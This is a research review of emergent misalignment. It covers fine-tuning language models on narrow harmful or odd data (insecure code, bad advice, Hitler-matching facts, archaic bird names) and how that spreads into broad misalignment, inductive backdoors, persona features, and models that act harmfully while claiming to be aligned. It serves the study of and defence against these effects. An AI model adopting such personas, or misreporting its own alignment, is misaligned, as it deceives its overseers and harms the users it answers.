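A lesson can spread even when its content is harmless. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples of bird names that people used in the 19th century but not today. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and giving the number of U.S. states as 38.

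Other small datasets had similar effects. Training on former German names for cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model act as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes led it to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Another dataset contained 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. No single answer was harmful or enough to identify him, but the model trained on them took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

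Their explanation compares three assistants that the model might learn to be. One is modern, one belongs to the 19th century in every conversation, and one becomes Victorian only when asked about birds. The training data fits the last two equally well:

P(data | 19th century always) ≈ P(data | 19th century for birds only) ≫ P(data | modern)

The data therefore fit both the broad lesson and the narrow one, so something else must favour the broad one. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning penalises complicated behaviour, and that GPT-4.1's training data included many 19th-century speakers but none who sounded Victorian only when discussing birds. They offer this as an explanation after the fact, not as a theory that can predict the effect of fine-tuning on a new dataset.

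Their examples weaken the case that emergent misalignment is specific to harmful data. They also fit the broader pattern that spread depends on what a model already associates with the training examples. Surface form also affects spread. In the earlier work, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences that often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment was strongest when they formatted their questions much like the training data.

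### How the measurement goes wrong

A misalignment rate depends on the questions, the judge model and the score cut-offs, which differ between studies. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that many studies use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten. When they re-scored the same answers, changing the judge model and whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

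Papers even differ in what they count as misaligned. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and a stricter grader, which did not count a mere desire for more power. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) sets the coherence cut-off at 30 instead of 50, which lets in more confused answers. A difference between two papers' rates can therefore be due more to the scoring than to the models.

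Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general abilities, and a judge may give a confused or mistaken answer a low alignment score. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes an insecure-code model that often failed to answer at all and felt like an older, less restrained text predictor. When Wang and colleagues trained on wrong answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

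Many studies also lack a benign control that is as unusual as the harmful data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on unpopular tastes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives an example from a dataset of this type, an assistant admitting that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. The judge marked 5.88% of the fine-tuned Llama model's coherent answers as misaligned, and 4.52% after training on harmless but scatological material. Without such a control, researchers could not attribute a rate of around 5% after training on bad advice to the advice being bad.

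The opposite error is to miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on data that was half ordinary chat and half bad advice, and only one was significantly misaligned, at 18%. The chat data might have prevented the spread, or the test might have missed it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% chat, and it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when the instructions asked for the answer as a piece of Python text.

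### A benchmark that separates behaviours

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called EMERGE to deal with these problems. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence). The benchmark leaves out items on the subject each model was fine-tuned on. Two judge models score the answers, and separate tests measure capability.

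EMERGE compares each model with itself before fine-tuning:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves on every item. Because the shift is the increase in misbehavior divided by the largest increase possible, a modest change can look large. For example, Google's Gemma-4-31B was already deceptive on about 70% of the deception items, so a rise of about 12 percentage points became a shift of roughly 0.4.

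Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts but good answers. The average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after the controls, so fine-tuning on the same subjects was not enough to cause the shift. Loss of capability explained little of the shift on average. Ministral-3-14B may be the exception, because it had the largest shift, 0.565, and also lost 6.7 percentage points on the capability tests. They found no clear relationship between model size and shift.

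The original eight questions measured the overall size of the change reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.84 across the fine-tuned models, but were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.00 on these questions, averaged over the eight models, yet the fine-tuning shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

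EMERGE mainly measures change outside the training domain, which is only the numerator of the spread ratio. For two datasets, Domingues and colleagues also report the change in the trained behaviour, so averaging their figures over the eight models gives a rough estimate of spread.

| Trained behaviour | Shift in that behaviour | Average shift in other behaviours | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
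| Sycophancy | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The two datasets changed other behaviours by almost the same amount, but the sycophancy lesson spread further relative to how well the models had learned it. These estimates are imprecise because the trained behaviours were measured on only 23 and 71 questions, about subjects absent from the training data.

The same check makes the benchmark's best result poor evidence that a model can keep a lesson narrow. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent Alibaba model, had an average shift of only 0.001, but it also showed no increase in hallucination or sycophancy after training on them, so its spread would be zero divided by zero. Domingues and colleagues suspect the training method, which used low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen model. In 48 of this model's 64 layers, the adapters did not touch the parts that combine information from different words.

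All these figures come from one training run per combination of model and dataset. Language models judged the answers, and they agreed only moderately with a person who labelled a sample of them. Agreement was weakest for deception and for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If narrow training simply made a model adopt a villainous character, its description of itself should change along with its behaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. The researchers asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and a judge rated how harmful the answers were. In a separate test of 150 trials, the model read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and chose the one it resembled.

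| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten runs | Trials in which the model chose the misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues say models in the top row have a coherent persona, because their behaviour and self-description match. They call the others inverted. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly for 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones. The inverted models rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself, so the training had some effect on their self-description.

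The two groups may differ because of how the training examples were written rather than their subject, since all three datasets in the top row came from the same earlier paper. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that these three datasets cluster together and lie far from insecure code. Either way, harmful behaviour spread to new subjects in all six models, while self-description changed fully in only three. A single number for spread would not show this difference, and asking a model whether it is aligned is an unreliable way to find out.

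### The same learning rule in every experiment

Every model in these experiments learned through backpropagation, including those trained by reinforcement learning. The reward in reinforcement learning was a single number, rather like the dopamine signal in a three-factor rule, but backpropagation still turned it into a separate correction for each trainable weight.

The experiments rule out the simplest version of the claim, that backpropagation spreads every narrow lesson widely. The same method produced broad misalignment after training on wrong answers but almost none after training on correct answers to the same questions. The result also depended on how the request was framed, which model was used and how closely the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

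These studies cannot show whether backpropagation is necessary for the spread, or makes it worse, because none of them includes a model trained without it. They changed the data and the model but not the teaching signal, which is the part of Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula that the learning rule controls. A local rule could spread the lesson just as far or confine it, and a 20% misalignment rate in GPT-4o is compatible with either.

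## How many weights fine-tuning changes, and whether larger changes spread further

Backpropagation computes a gradient for every trainable weight. It is easy to infer that fine-tuning therefore changes the whole network, and that lessons spread because so much of the network has changed. But the size of an update is only one of the things that determine its effect on a given input. For a small update, the change in the output for an input x′ is approximately

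change in f(x′) ≈ |g′| × |Δθ| × cos φ

Here Δθ is the list of all the weight changes, and its norm |Δθ| is the square root of the sum of their squares. The list g′ is the gradient of the output for x′, and φ is the angle between Δθ and g′. A small update along g′ can change the output for x′ much more than a large update perpendicular to g′, which barely changes it.

### How few numbers a lesson needs

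Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much freedom fine-tuning requires. Instead of training the weights θ directly, they trained a short list of d numbers, z, and used a fixed random projection P to spread those numbers over the whole model:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

The starting weights θ₀ stay fixed, and the intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trained values, d, that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019 with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only about 200 values to learn to recognise paraphrases, and about 800 to learn to recognise whether two questions meant the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer values. The intrinsic dimension also fell steadily during the pretraining of a smaller version of RoBERTa.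 Aghajanyan and colleagues infer that pretraining builds general representations, so that a few additional values are enough to specify a new task.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) build a similar restriction into everyday fine-tuning. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the addition to a frozen weight matrix W consists of two lists, a and b:

output = Wx + s (a · x) b

The adapter reduces the input x to a single number, a · x, multiplies it by a fixed scaling factor s, and adds that multiple of b to the output. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, or about 26.2 million, the lists a and b contain 10,240 trainable numbers in total, 0.04% as many. A rank-32 adapter has 32 such pairs of lists, or 1.25% as many numbers as the matrix.

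An adapter has few trained numbers, but together with the frozen matrix it acts like one matrix in which nearly all 26.2 million entries have changed. The adapter's rank limits the number of independent directions in which the update can push the output. An update can have full rank and still change few entries. Raising only the 5,120 weights on the diagonal by the same amount would change 0.02% of the entries but could push the output in 5,120 directions.

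Rank-1 adapters are enough to produce emergent misalignment, as Turner and colleagues showed in 2025. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reuses their set-up on Qwen2.5-14B. One version trains a single rank-1 adapter with a scaling factor of 256 and freezes all the original weights. The formula shows how such a small addition can have broad effects. The adapter adds some amount of b to the model's activity whatever the subject of the prompt, unless a · x happens to be zero. If later layers respond to b by producing harmful text, they can do so in conversations about almost anything.

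### Adapters and full fine-tuning on the same data

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that full fine-tuning on insecure code caused less misalignment than training an adapter. If changing more of the network spread a lesson further, full fine-tuning should have caused more. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples and asked it the usual eight questions. They report misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones.

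| Method | Trainable numbers per 5,120 × 5,120 matrix | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10,240 | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 81,920 | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 327,680 | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 655,360 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26,214,400 | 0.1% |

Each row comes from one training run, but Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison between rank 32 and full fine-tuning with four more runs of each. These runs averaged 3.4% for rank 32 and 0.3% for full fine-tuning, though one rank-32 run showed no effect. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed close to zero with either method.

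Full fine-tuning avoided the spread seen at rank 1, even though it changed the model more and still taught it the narrow lesson. The share of answers containing insecure code rose unevenly with rank, from 1.4% at rank 1 to 5.4% at rank 64. The fully fine-tuned model also learned to write insecure code, and its internal activity moved about 1.75 times as far from the original model's as the rank-1 model's did.

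To test whether the size of the weight update mattered, Drake and Eberstadt then repeated full fine-tuning with an increasingly strong penalty on distance from the starting weights. At the strongest setting, the model no longer wrote insecure code, and its misalignment rate was still only 1.1%. A smaller update did not produce the broad misbehaviour seen with adapters. Because full fine-tuning caused almost no misalignment to begin with, the test couldn't show whether a smaller update would reduce it.

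Their explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn a separate solution for insecure code, whereas full fine-tuning has enough. With a low-rank adapter, it is easier to strengthen a direction in the model's activity that already produces harmful behaviour in general and also helps with this task. Rank may not be the only reason, since the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 adapters at every learning rate tested. But fit can't fully explain the pattern either, because full fine-tuning fitted the data slightly worse than the rank-32 adapter and still caused less misalignment.

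The pattern depends on the model and the data. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights had low misalignment at every adapter rank after training on insecure code. After training on bad medical advice, the 32-billion-weight model became broadly misaligned at a rate of about 25% with a rank-32 adapter and 22% with full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning does not always prevent broad misalignment. All of these models learned by backpropagation, yet the misalignment rate after the same insecure-code training varied by a factor of ten or more depending on which weight changes the training allowed.

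### Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

Training may leave most of a model's weights unchanged even when it can change all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Across seven training algorithms and ten models, reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, changed 85% to 94%.

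Nearly every matrix in the network had a similar share of the changed weights, and the average rank of the updates was above 99% of the maximum. A rank-1 adapter, by contrast, changes nearly all the entries of a matrix but in only one direction. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but froze all but the changed weights, the resulting model was almost identical and did at least as well on the tests.

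Rounding makes it harder to count how many weights changed. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that can disappear in rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues also treated differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Their figures therefore count the weights that moved by a noticeable amount, not all those that received a gradient. Rounding alone can't explain the contrast with supervised fine-tuning, which used the same format. But reinforcement learning may look sparser partly because it takes smaller steps, many of which rounding could hide.

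Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. The answers a model produces during reinforcement learning are already likely under its current weights, so learning from them requires little change. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers also produced sparse updates. Two common safeguards, limiting the gradient's size and penalizing departures from the original model's outputs, had little effect on sparsity.

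The source of the data may also explain why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites two earlier results. One found that forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the probabilities of a model's outputs have shifted. The other traced reinforcement learning's advantage to training on a model's own answers. *CapTrack* (2026) likewise found substantially more forgetting after fine-tuning on instructions than after preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another.

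A harmful lesson can still spread when fine-tuning causes less forgetting, because a model can keep its knowledge of chemistry, for example, and use it differently. Wang and colleagues made o3-mini broadly misaligned just by rewarding it for wrong answers.

### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

Evolution strategies offer a more direct test of the role of backpropagation, because they do without it. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* introduced the method for fine-tuning all the weights of language models with billions of them. The algorithm makes N copies of a model, adds different random noise to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the original model towards the noise in the copies that scored well:

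θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ zᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise for copy i, α is the step size, and zᵢ is the copy's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose a model has two weights and two copies. The copy with the better score (z = 1) has noise (1, −1), and the copy with the worse score (z = −1) has noise (0.5, 1). The weights then move by α × (0.25, −1). The second weight moves four times as far as the first, and would do so even if it had no influence on the score. With more copies, these chance movements tend to cancel out.

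Evolution strategies are usually compared with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses backpropagation. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with both methods on Countdown, a number puzzle. Evolution strategies changed far more of the weights and moved them about 1,000 times as far in total. They also reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, by about 10% from its peak, and the decline continued after performance on the puzzle had levelled off. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attributed the forgetting to the size and density of the updates, but they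 had measured it in only one model, with one training task and one test.

#### Why the updates are so large

Most of the distance appears to be noise. When a weight has little influence on the score, its accidental movements add up to a random walk. Hoy and colleagues calculate the expected squared distance as

|Δθ|² = α² × T × d ÷ N

for T steps and d weights. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, using a step size of 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 steps per task. The formula predicts a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00, compared with 1.00 and 1.84 under GRPO.

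A random direction among 4 billion weights is almost perpendicular to any particular gradient, with the cosine of the angle typically about 0.000016. By the approximation at the start of this section, a random displacement of 173 would affect one output about as much as a displacement of 0.003 straight along its gradient. The approximation is less reliable for such a large displacement, but it shows why the two methods' distances are not comparable. When Hoy and colleagues moved models step by step along each method's direction, general abilities declined faster with distance along the GRPO direction than along the evolution-strategies direction or a random one.

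#### Whether the other abilities recover

Two further studies dispute that evolution strategies must cause serious forgetting. In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), some of whom developed the method, describe the forgetting as drift that often reverses. In one of their runs, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 percentage points over the first 300 steps and then returned to its original level. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that other abilities mostly survived.

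| Study | Distance moved, relative to GRPO | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | About 1,000 times | HellaSwag down about 10% from its peak; stable under GRPO |
| Hoy and colleagues | 87–107 times | General knowledge down 3.7 points, instruction-following up 2.2; under GRPO, up 0.8 and down 1.3 |
| Schweighofer and colleagues | About 100 times | Median change of −2.5 points; +0.3 under GRPO |
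| Ba and colleagues | 41–44 times | In three models, more questions solved at least once in 32 tries; fewer under GRPO |

GRPO was not always the safer method. In one of Schweighofer and colleagues' experiments, training on logic problems with GRPO caused a large drop in performance on school mathematics.

The studies also disagree about the cause. Ba and colleagues suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its 200 training examples. Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on 200 examples, but they varied the number of copies. Average accuracy on other tasks fell by 5.2 points with 30 copies and by 0.6 with 128, and rose by 0.3 with 256. Because the number of examples stayed the same, this result favours the random walk as the explanation. With only 30 copies, a gentle pull back towards the starting weights worked almost as well as using more copies. Even then, the weights moved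 more than ten times as far as under GRPO, although the outputs on other tasks shifted by about the same amount as under GRPO.

Ba and colleagues found that a few larger weight changes produced most of what their models learned in fine-tuning. In three of the four models, about 93% of the changes were below 0.0015, and when they reset the smallest changes to zero after training, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had removed a very large share. The many small changes could still harm the models' other abilities.

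Hoy and colleagues came closest to measuring spread. After each training stage, they divided the average shift in outputs on the other three tasks by the shift on the trained task. The ratio was 0.53 for evolution strategies, which don't use backpropagation, and 0.23 for GRPO, which does. The evolution strategies figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.41 across three runs. Some of the wider spread was useful, since chemistry accuracy rose from 63% to about 69% before the model had trained on any chemistry.

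#### Gradient-free but not local

These experiments show that removing backpropagation doesn't necessarily confine a lesson, but they don't test the brain's kind of plasticity. Evolution strategies use a shared score that resembles a broadcast reward signal, but their update formula ignores the activity of the two units each connection joins. They therefore change connections from silent neurons, which Hebb's rule or a three-factor rule would leave unchanged. They also compare many altered copies of the whole network, which a brain does not have. On average, their update follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the overall score, so they optimize the same kind of global objective as GRPO, with much more noise.

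### Choosing which weights to change

Changing fewer weights can protect a model from forgetting if unrelated inputs don't use those weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tests this with memory layers, which contain a large table of slots. The model reads only a few slots for each input. Fine-tuning updates only the slots most relevant to the new data. The method selects them with TF-IDF, a text-search score that is high for items common in one document and rare in others. On factual questions, this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning or low-rank adapters.

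*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models. These models learned new facts quickly and forgot very little, while full fine-tuning learned less and severely damaged mathematical reasoning. Both papers still use backpropagation, and the protection against forgetting comes from limiting which weights it can change and which inputs use them. The sparse updates in reinforcement learning differ because they are in matrices that the model uses for every input.

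However, facts are easier to confine to a few slots than habits are. A question about one person may never use the slot that holds a fact about another, but a habit such as giving careless advice could affect how a model uses many slots. These experiments did not test whether memory layers would confine emergent misalignment.

A single matrix can also cause most of the forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), a rank-16 adapter reduced forgetting by only 12% when a Qwen model learned from Korean text, and it reduced the new learning by 27%. Most of that protection came from freezing the output head, the final matrix, which turns the model's activity into a score for each possible next token. Training the head at the adapter's high learning rate increased forgetting 23-fold. Adjusting one optimiser setting for the head alone removed 91% of the forgetting without lowering the learning rate.

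Update size is still useful for comparing runs of the same method. With evolution strategies, more copies meant a shorter random walk and less forgetting. But across methods, neither the distance the weights move nor the number that change reliably predicts how far a lesson spreads. A rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly harmful, while full fine-tuning on the same insecure code may leave its other answers almost unchanged. Predicting that spread requires knowing which inputs rely on the changed weights and which way the update pushes the model's responses to them.

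## Shared representations or the update rule: finding the cause in language models

Pretraining, the first phase of training on general text, largely determines which weights a model uses for which inputs. A narrow lesson might therefore spread because pretraining gave the model representations that many subjects share. It might also spread because of how gradient descent changes the weights during fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested, since researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods.

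### The inference and accumulation accounts

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf tests two explanations against each other.

On the inference account, the training examples are evidence about their author. Competent code with hidden flaws is more likely to come from a careless or malicious author than from a good one. Fine-tuning shifts an internal variable for the kind of author the model is imitating, and answers on every subject change because they all depend on that variable. The effect can be weaker when the flaws have a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, because a good author could also have written them.

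According to the accumulation account, a narrow lesson spreads because training changes the weights in whatever directions reduce error on the narrow task. Some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour, and these side effects add up.

The two accounts lead to different predictions:

- If the inference account is right, the link between the narrow lesson and broad misbehaviour exists before fine-tuning begins. If side effects accumulate, the link can develop during training.
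- Blocking a few specific directions in the model's activity should prevent the spread if they carry the author variable. Scattered side effects would find other routes.
- Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects should strengthen the evidence for a generally bad author. Side effects alone give no reason to expect a stronger result.

The accounts are not complete alternatives, because gradient descent also has to produce any shift in the author variable. A one-layer network with three inputs shows how the two fit together. The first input stands for the author and has an activity of g for every question. The other two stand for code and medicine, and each has an activity of 1 for questions on its own subject and 0 otherwise. A code question is then (g, 1, 0) and a medical question is (g, 0, 1). After one training step on the code question,

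spread = g² ÷ (g² + 1)

The spread is 0.5 with g = 1 and 0.9 with g = 3. Hebb's rule and gradient descent again give the same values. Here a strong shared input makes the lesson broad, and changing the learning rule would not narrow it.

### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Nadaf looked for a shared variable of this kind in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. Each layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running list of 5,120 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The model first answered questions about medicine, finance, sport and code. It then processed each answer twice, once after a description of the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the writer as careful. The answer's words were identical both times, so the average difference in activity over them came from the description.

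For each subject, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference, which together define a subspace. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Only about 18% of their shared core lay within the corresponding core for writing style, so the difference was mostly not one of tone. The model had this structure before any fine-tuning on bad data.

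The main experiment fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from its activity at three middle layers. To remove one direction u, of length 1, from the activity h, the calculation is

h ← h − (u · h) u

Nadaf lifted the block before testing the model. Other experiments added the subspace's main direction to the original model, or blocked the subspace in the weight updates instead of in the activity.

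| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace removed from activity during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary fine-tuning; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Main direction added to the original model, with no fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% with a random direction added |
| Subspace removed from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no filter |
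| Subspace removed from activity only after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 27.9% with no removal; 28.2% with a random subspace removed |

The 45.4% figure is for an addition 30% as large as the activity's typical size, and 98% of the answers were still coherent at that level. Removing the directions during training also worked with advice about extreme sports, where it reduced misalignment from 25.9% to 0.0%. These results favour the inference account, because adding or removing at most four directions per layer, found in advance, was enough to produce or prevent broad misalignment. However, removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The trained misbehaviour may also arise in other ways, or removal may be less effective at that stage.

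Gradients may still matter despite the gradient result. In that experiment, Nadaf trained only the two kinds of matrix that write into the residual stream, and stopped their updates from pointing along the subspace. Updates in other directions could still change what later layers computed, and so raise activity in the subspace indirectly. The lesson can evidently reach the subspace without updates that point along it.

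Removing the subspace from activity also changed the gradients. The removal was applied during training, so the backward pass went through it too, and no error signal could reach earlier layers along the removed directions. In terms of Bordelon and Pehlevan's kernel formula, the intervention changed both the overlap between activity patterns and the teaching signal, so it cannot show which of the two mattered.

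#### Mixed results on the other predictions

Nadaf tested whether the link exists before training by calculating the direction of the first weight update and how far it would shift the model's preference from aligned to misaligned answers on unrelated questions. The update from insecure code would shift it further than the update from the same code with an educational purpose in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The inference account predicts this, because only the implied intent differed.

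However, the difference was only about 7% of the shift that both datasets caused. Harmless chat data produced a larger shift than the insecure code. So did a version of the insecure code that Nadaf had scrambled so that answers no longer matched their prompts. Nadaf could not explain this shared effect. It looks more like the side effects described in the accumulation account than a conclusion about the author.

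The prediction about spreading bad data over more subjects also has weak support. Nadaf kept the total amount of bad data fixed, trained one model on all four subjects, and compared it with the sum of four adapters, each trained on one subject. The log probability of misaligned answers rose by 12.6 more in the four-subject model than with the summed adapters, but the difference became −9.2 once the calculation included the change for aligned answers. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, versus an average of 15.4% for the single-subject models, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

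#### Losing the narrow lesson too

The most serious limitation is that removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour the training was meant to teach. The share of reckless answers within the financial domain fell from 90.2% to 0.0%, so the experiment did not produce a narrow lesson.

The model may have learned to give bad financial advice by becoming a bad adviser in general, in which case blocking one would block the other. The intervention may also have removed the ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf could not separate these explanations, partly because the same alignment scale measured both the narrow and the broad behaviour, so anything that raised alignment everywhere would have reduced both.

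Removing a random subspace disturbs the model less than removing the persona subspace does, because random directions carry much less of the model's ordinary activity. This weakens the comparison between the two. All the results also come from one 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with adapters.

### Persona features in other models

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had already found signs of something like an author variable. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activity as a few active features out of a very large set, on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pretraining text. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. From 2.1 million features they chose 1,000 candidates, and from those the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

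OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the most powerful feature "toxic persona". It responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. Adding the feature's direction to GPT-4o's activity caused misaligned answers. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

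The change was also easy to reverse. After 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. A shift in one shared variable explains this recovery more simply than many unrelated side effects, which so few coding examples would be unlikely to undo completely. However, the test questions may have missed misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

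Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. One feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B raised misalignment to 62%, compared with 35% for the most misaligned of their fine-tuned models. Only 20% of the features that looked relevant caused misalignment, and those whose activity had changed most in fine-tuning were not the most effective at causing it. Several features can cause misalignment, and their effects differ. In Gemma 2, one feature produced fantasies of being worshipped and another produced rigid views on gender.

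*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and reports that three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning, besides shifting a model's default character, damages its ability to keep different characters distinct.

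The effect of fine-tuning depends on the kind of training text, which complicates the inference account. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the persona features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Evidence of a bad author is apparently not enough to cause emergent misalignment, perhaps because a story about a villain provides little information about how an assistant should answer questions.

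Human-written text can cause broad misalignment in a different format. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted and the most upvoted answers both caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. The result for upvoted answers is hard to explain on the inference account, because highly rated answers are poor evidence of a bad author.

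### Narrow and general solutions

A model that already has a shared persona variable could, in principle, still learn bad medical advice without using that variable. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in work later presented at ICLR 2026. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. If both rates started near zero, the spread was about 0.67 (40/60).

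The researchers first added good advice on other subjects to the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. With one bad example for every 12 good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also mostly failed to learn the narrow lesson, giving bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine:

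total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence again measures the shift from the original model's outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. If the penalty was too weak, a model could seem misaligned only on medical questions, but scaling up the changes to its weights revealed the broad misalignment.

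Backpropagation trained both the narrow model and the broad one, so it can confine a lesson when the loss includes a term that favors doing so. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice has no such term.

#### Why training prefers the general solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions using a single vector added to the model's activity, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. In all three cases, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data with a smaller weight change. It was also more stable, since random disturbances to the trained weights raised its loss more slowly. When the researchers trained a narrow model further without the KL penalty, it went back to the general solution.

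The three-input network shows why a narrow solution can need larger weights. Suppose g = 3 and the target output for the code question is 1. The table lists the smallest weights that meet this target and the smallest weights that also give an output of 0 for the medical question.

| Solution | Author weight | Code weight | Medicine weight | Output for code | Output for medicine | Size of the weight change |
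|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
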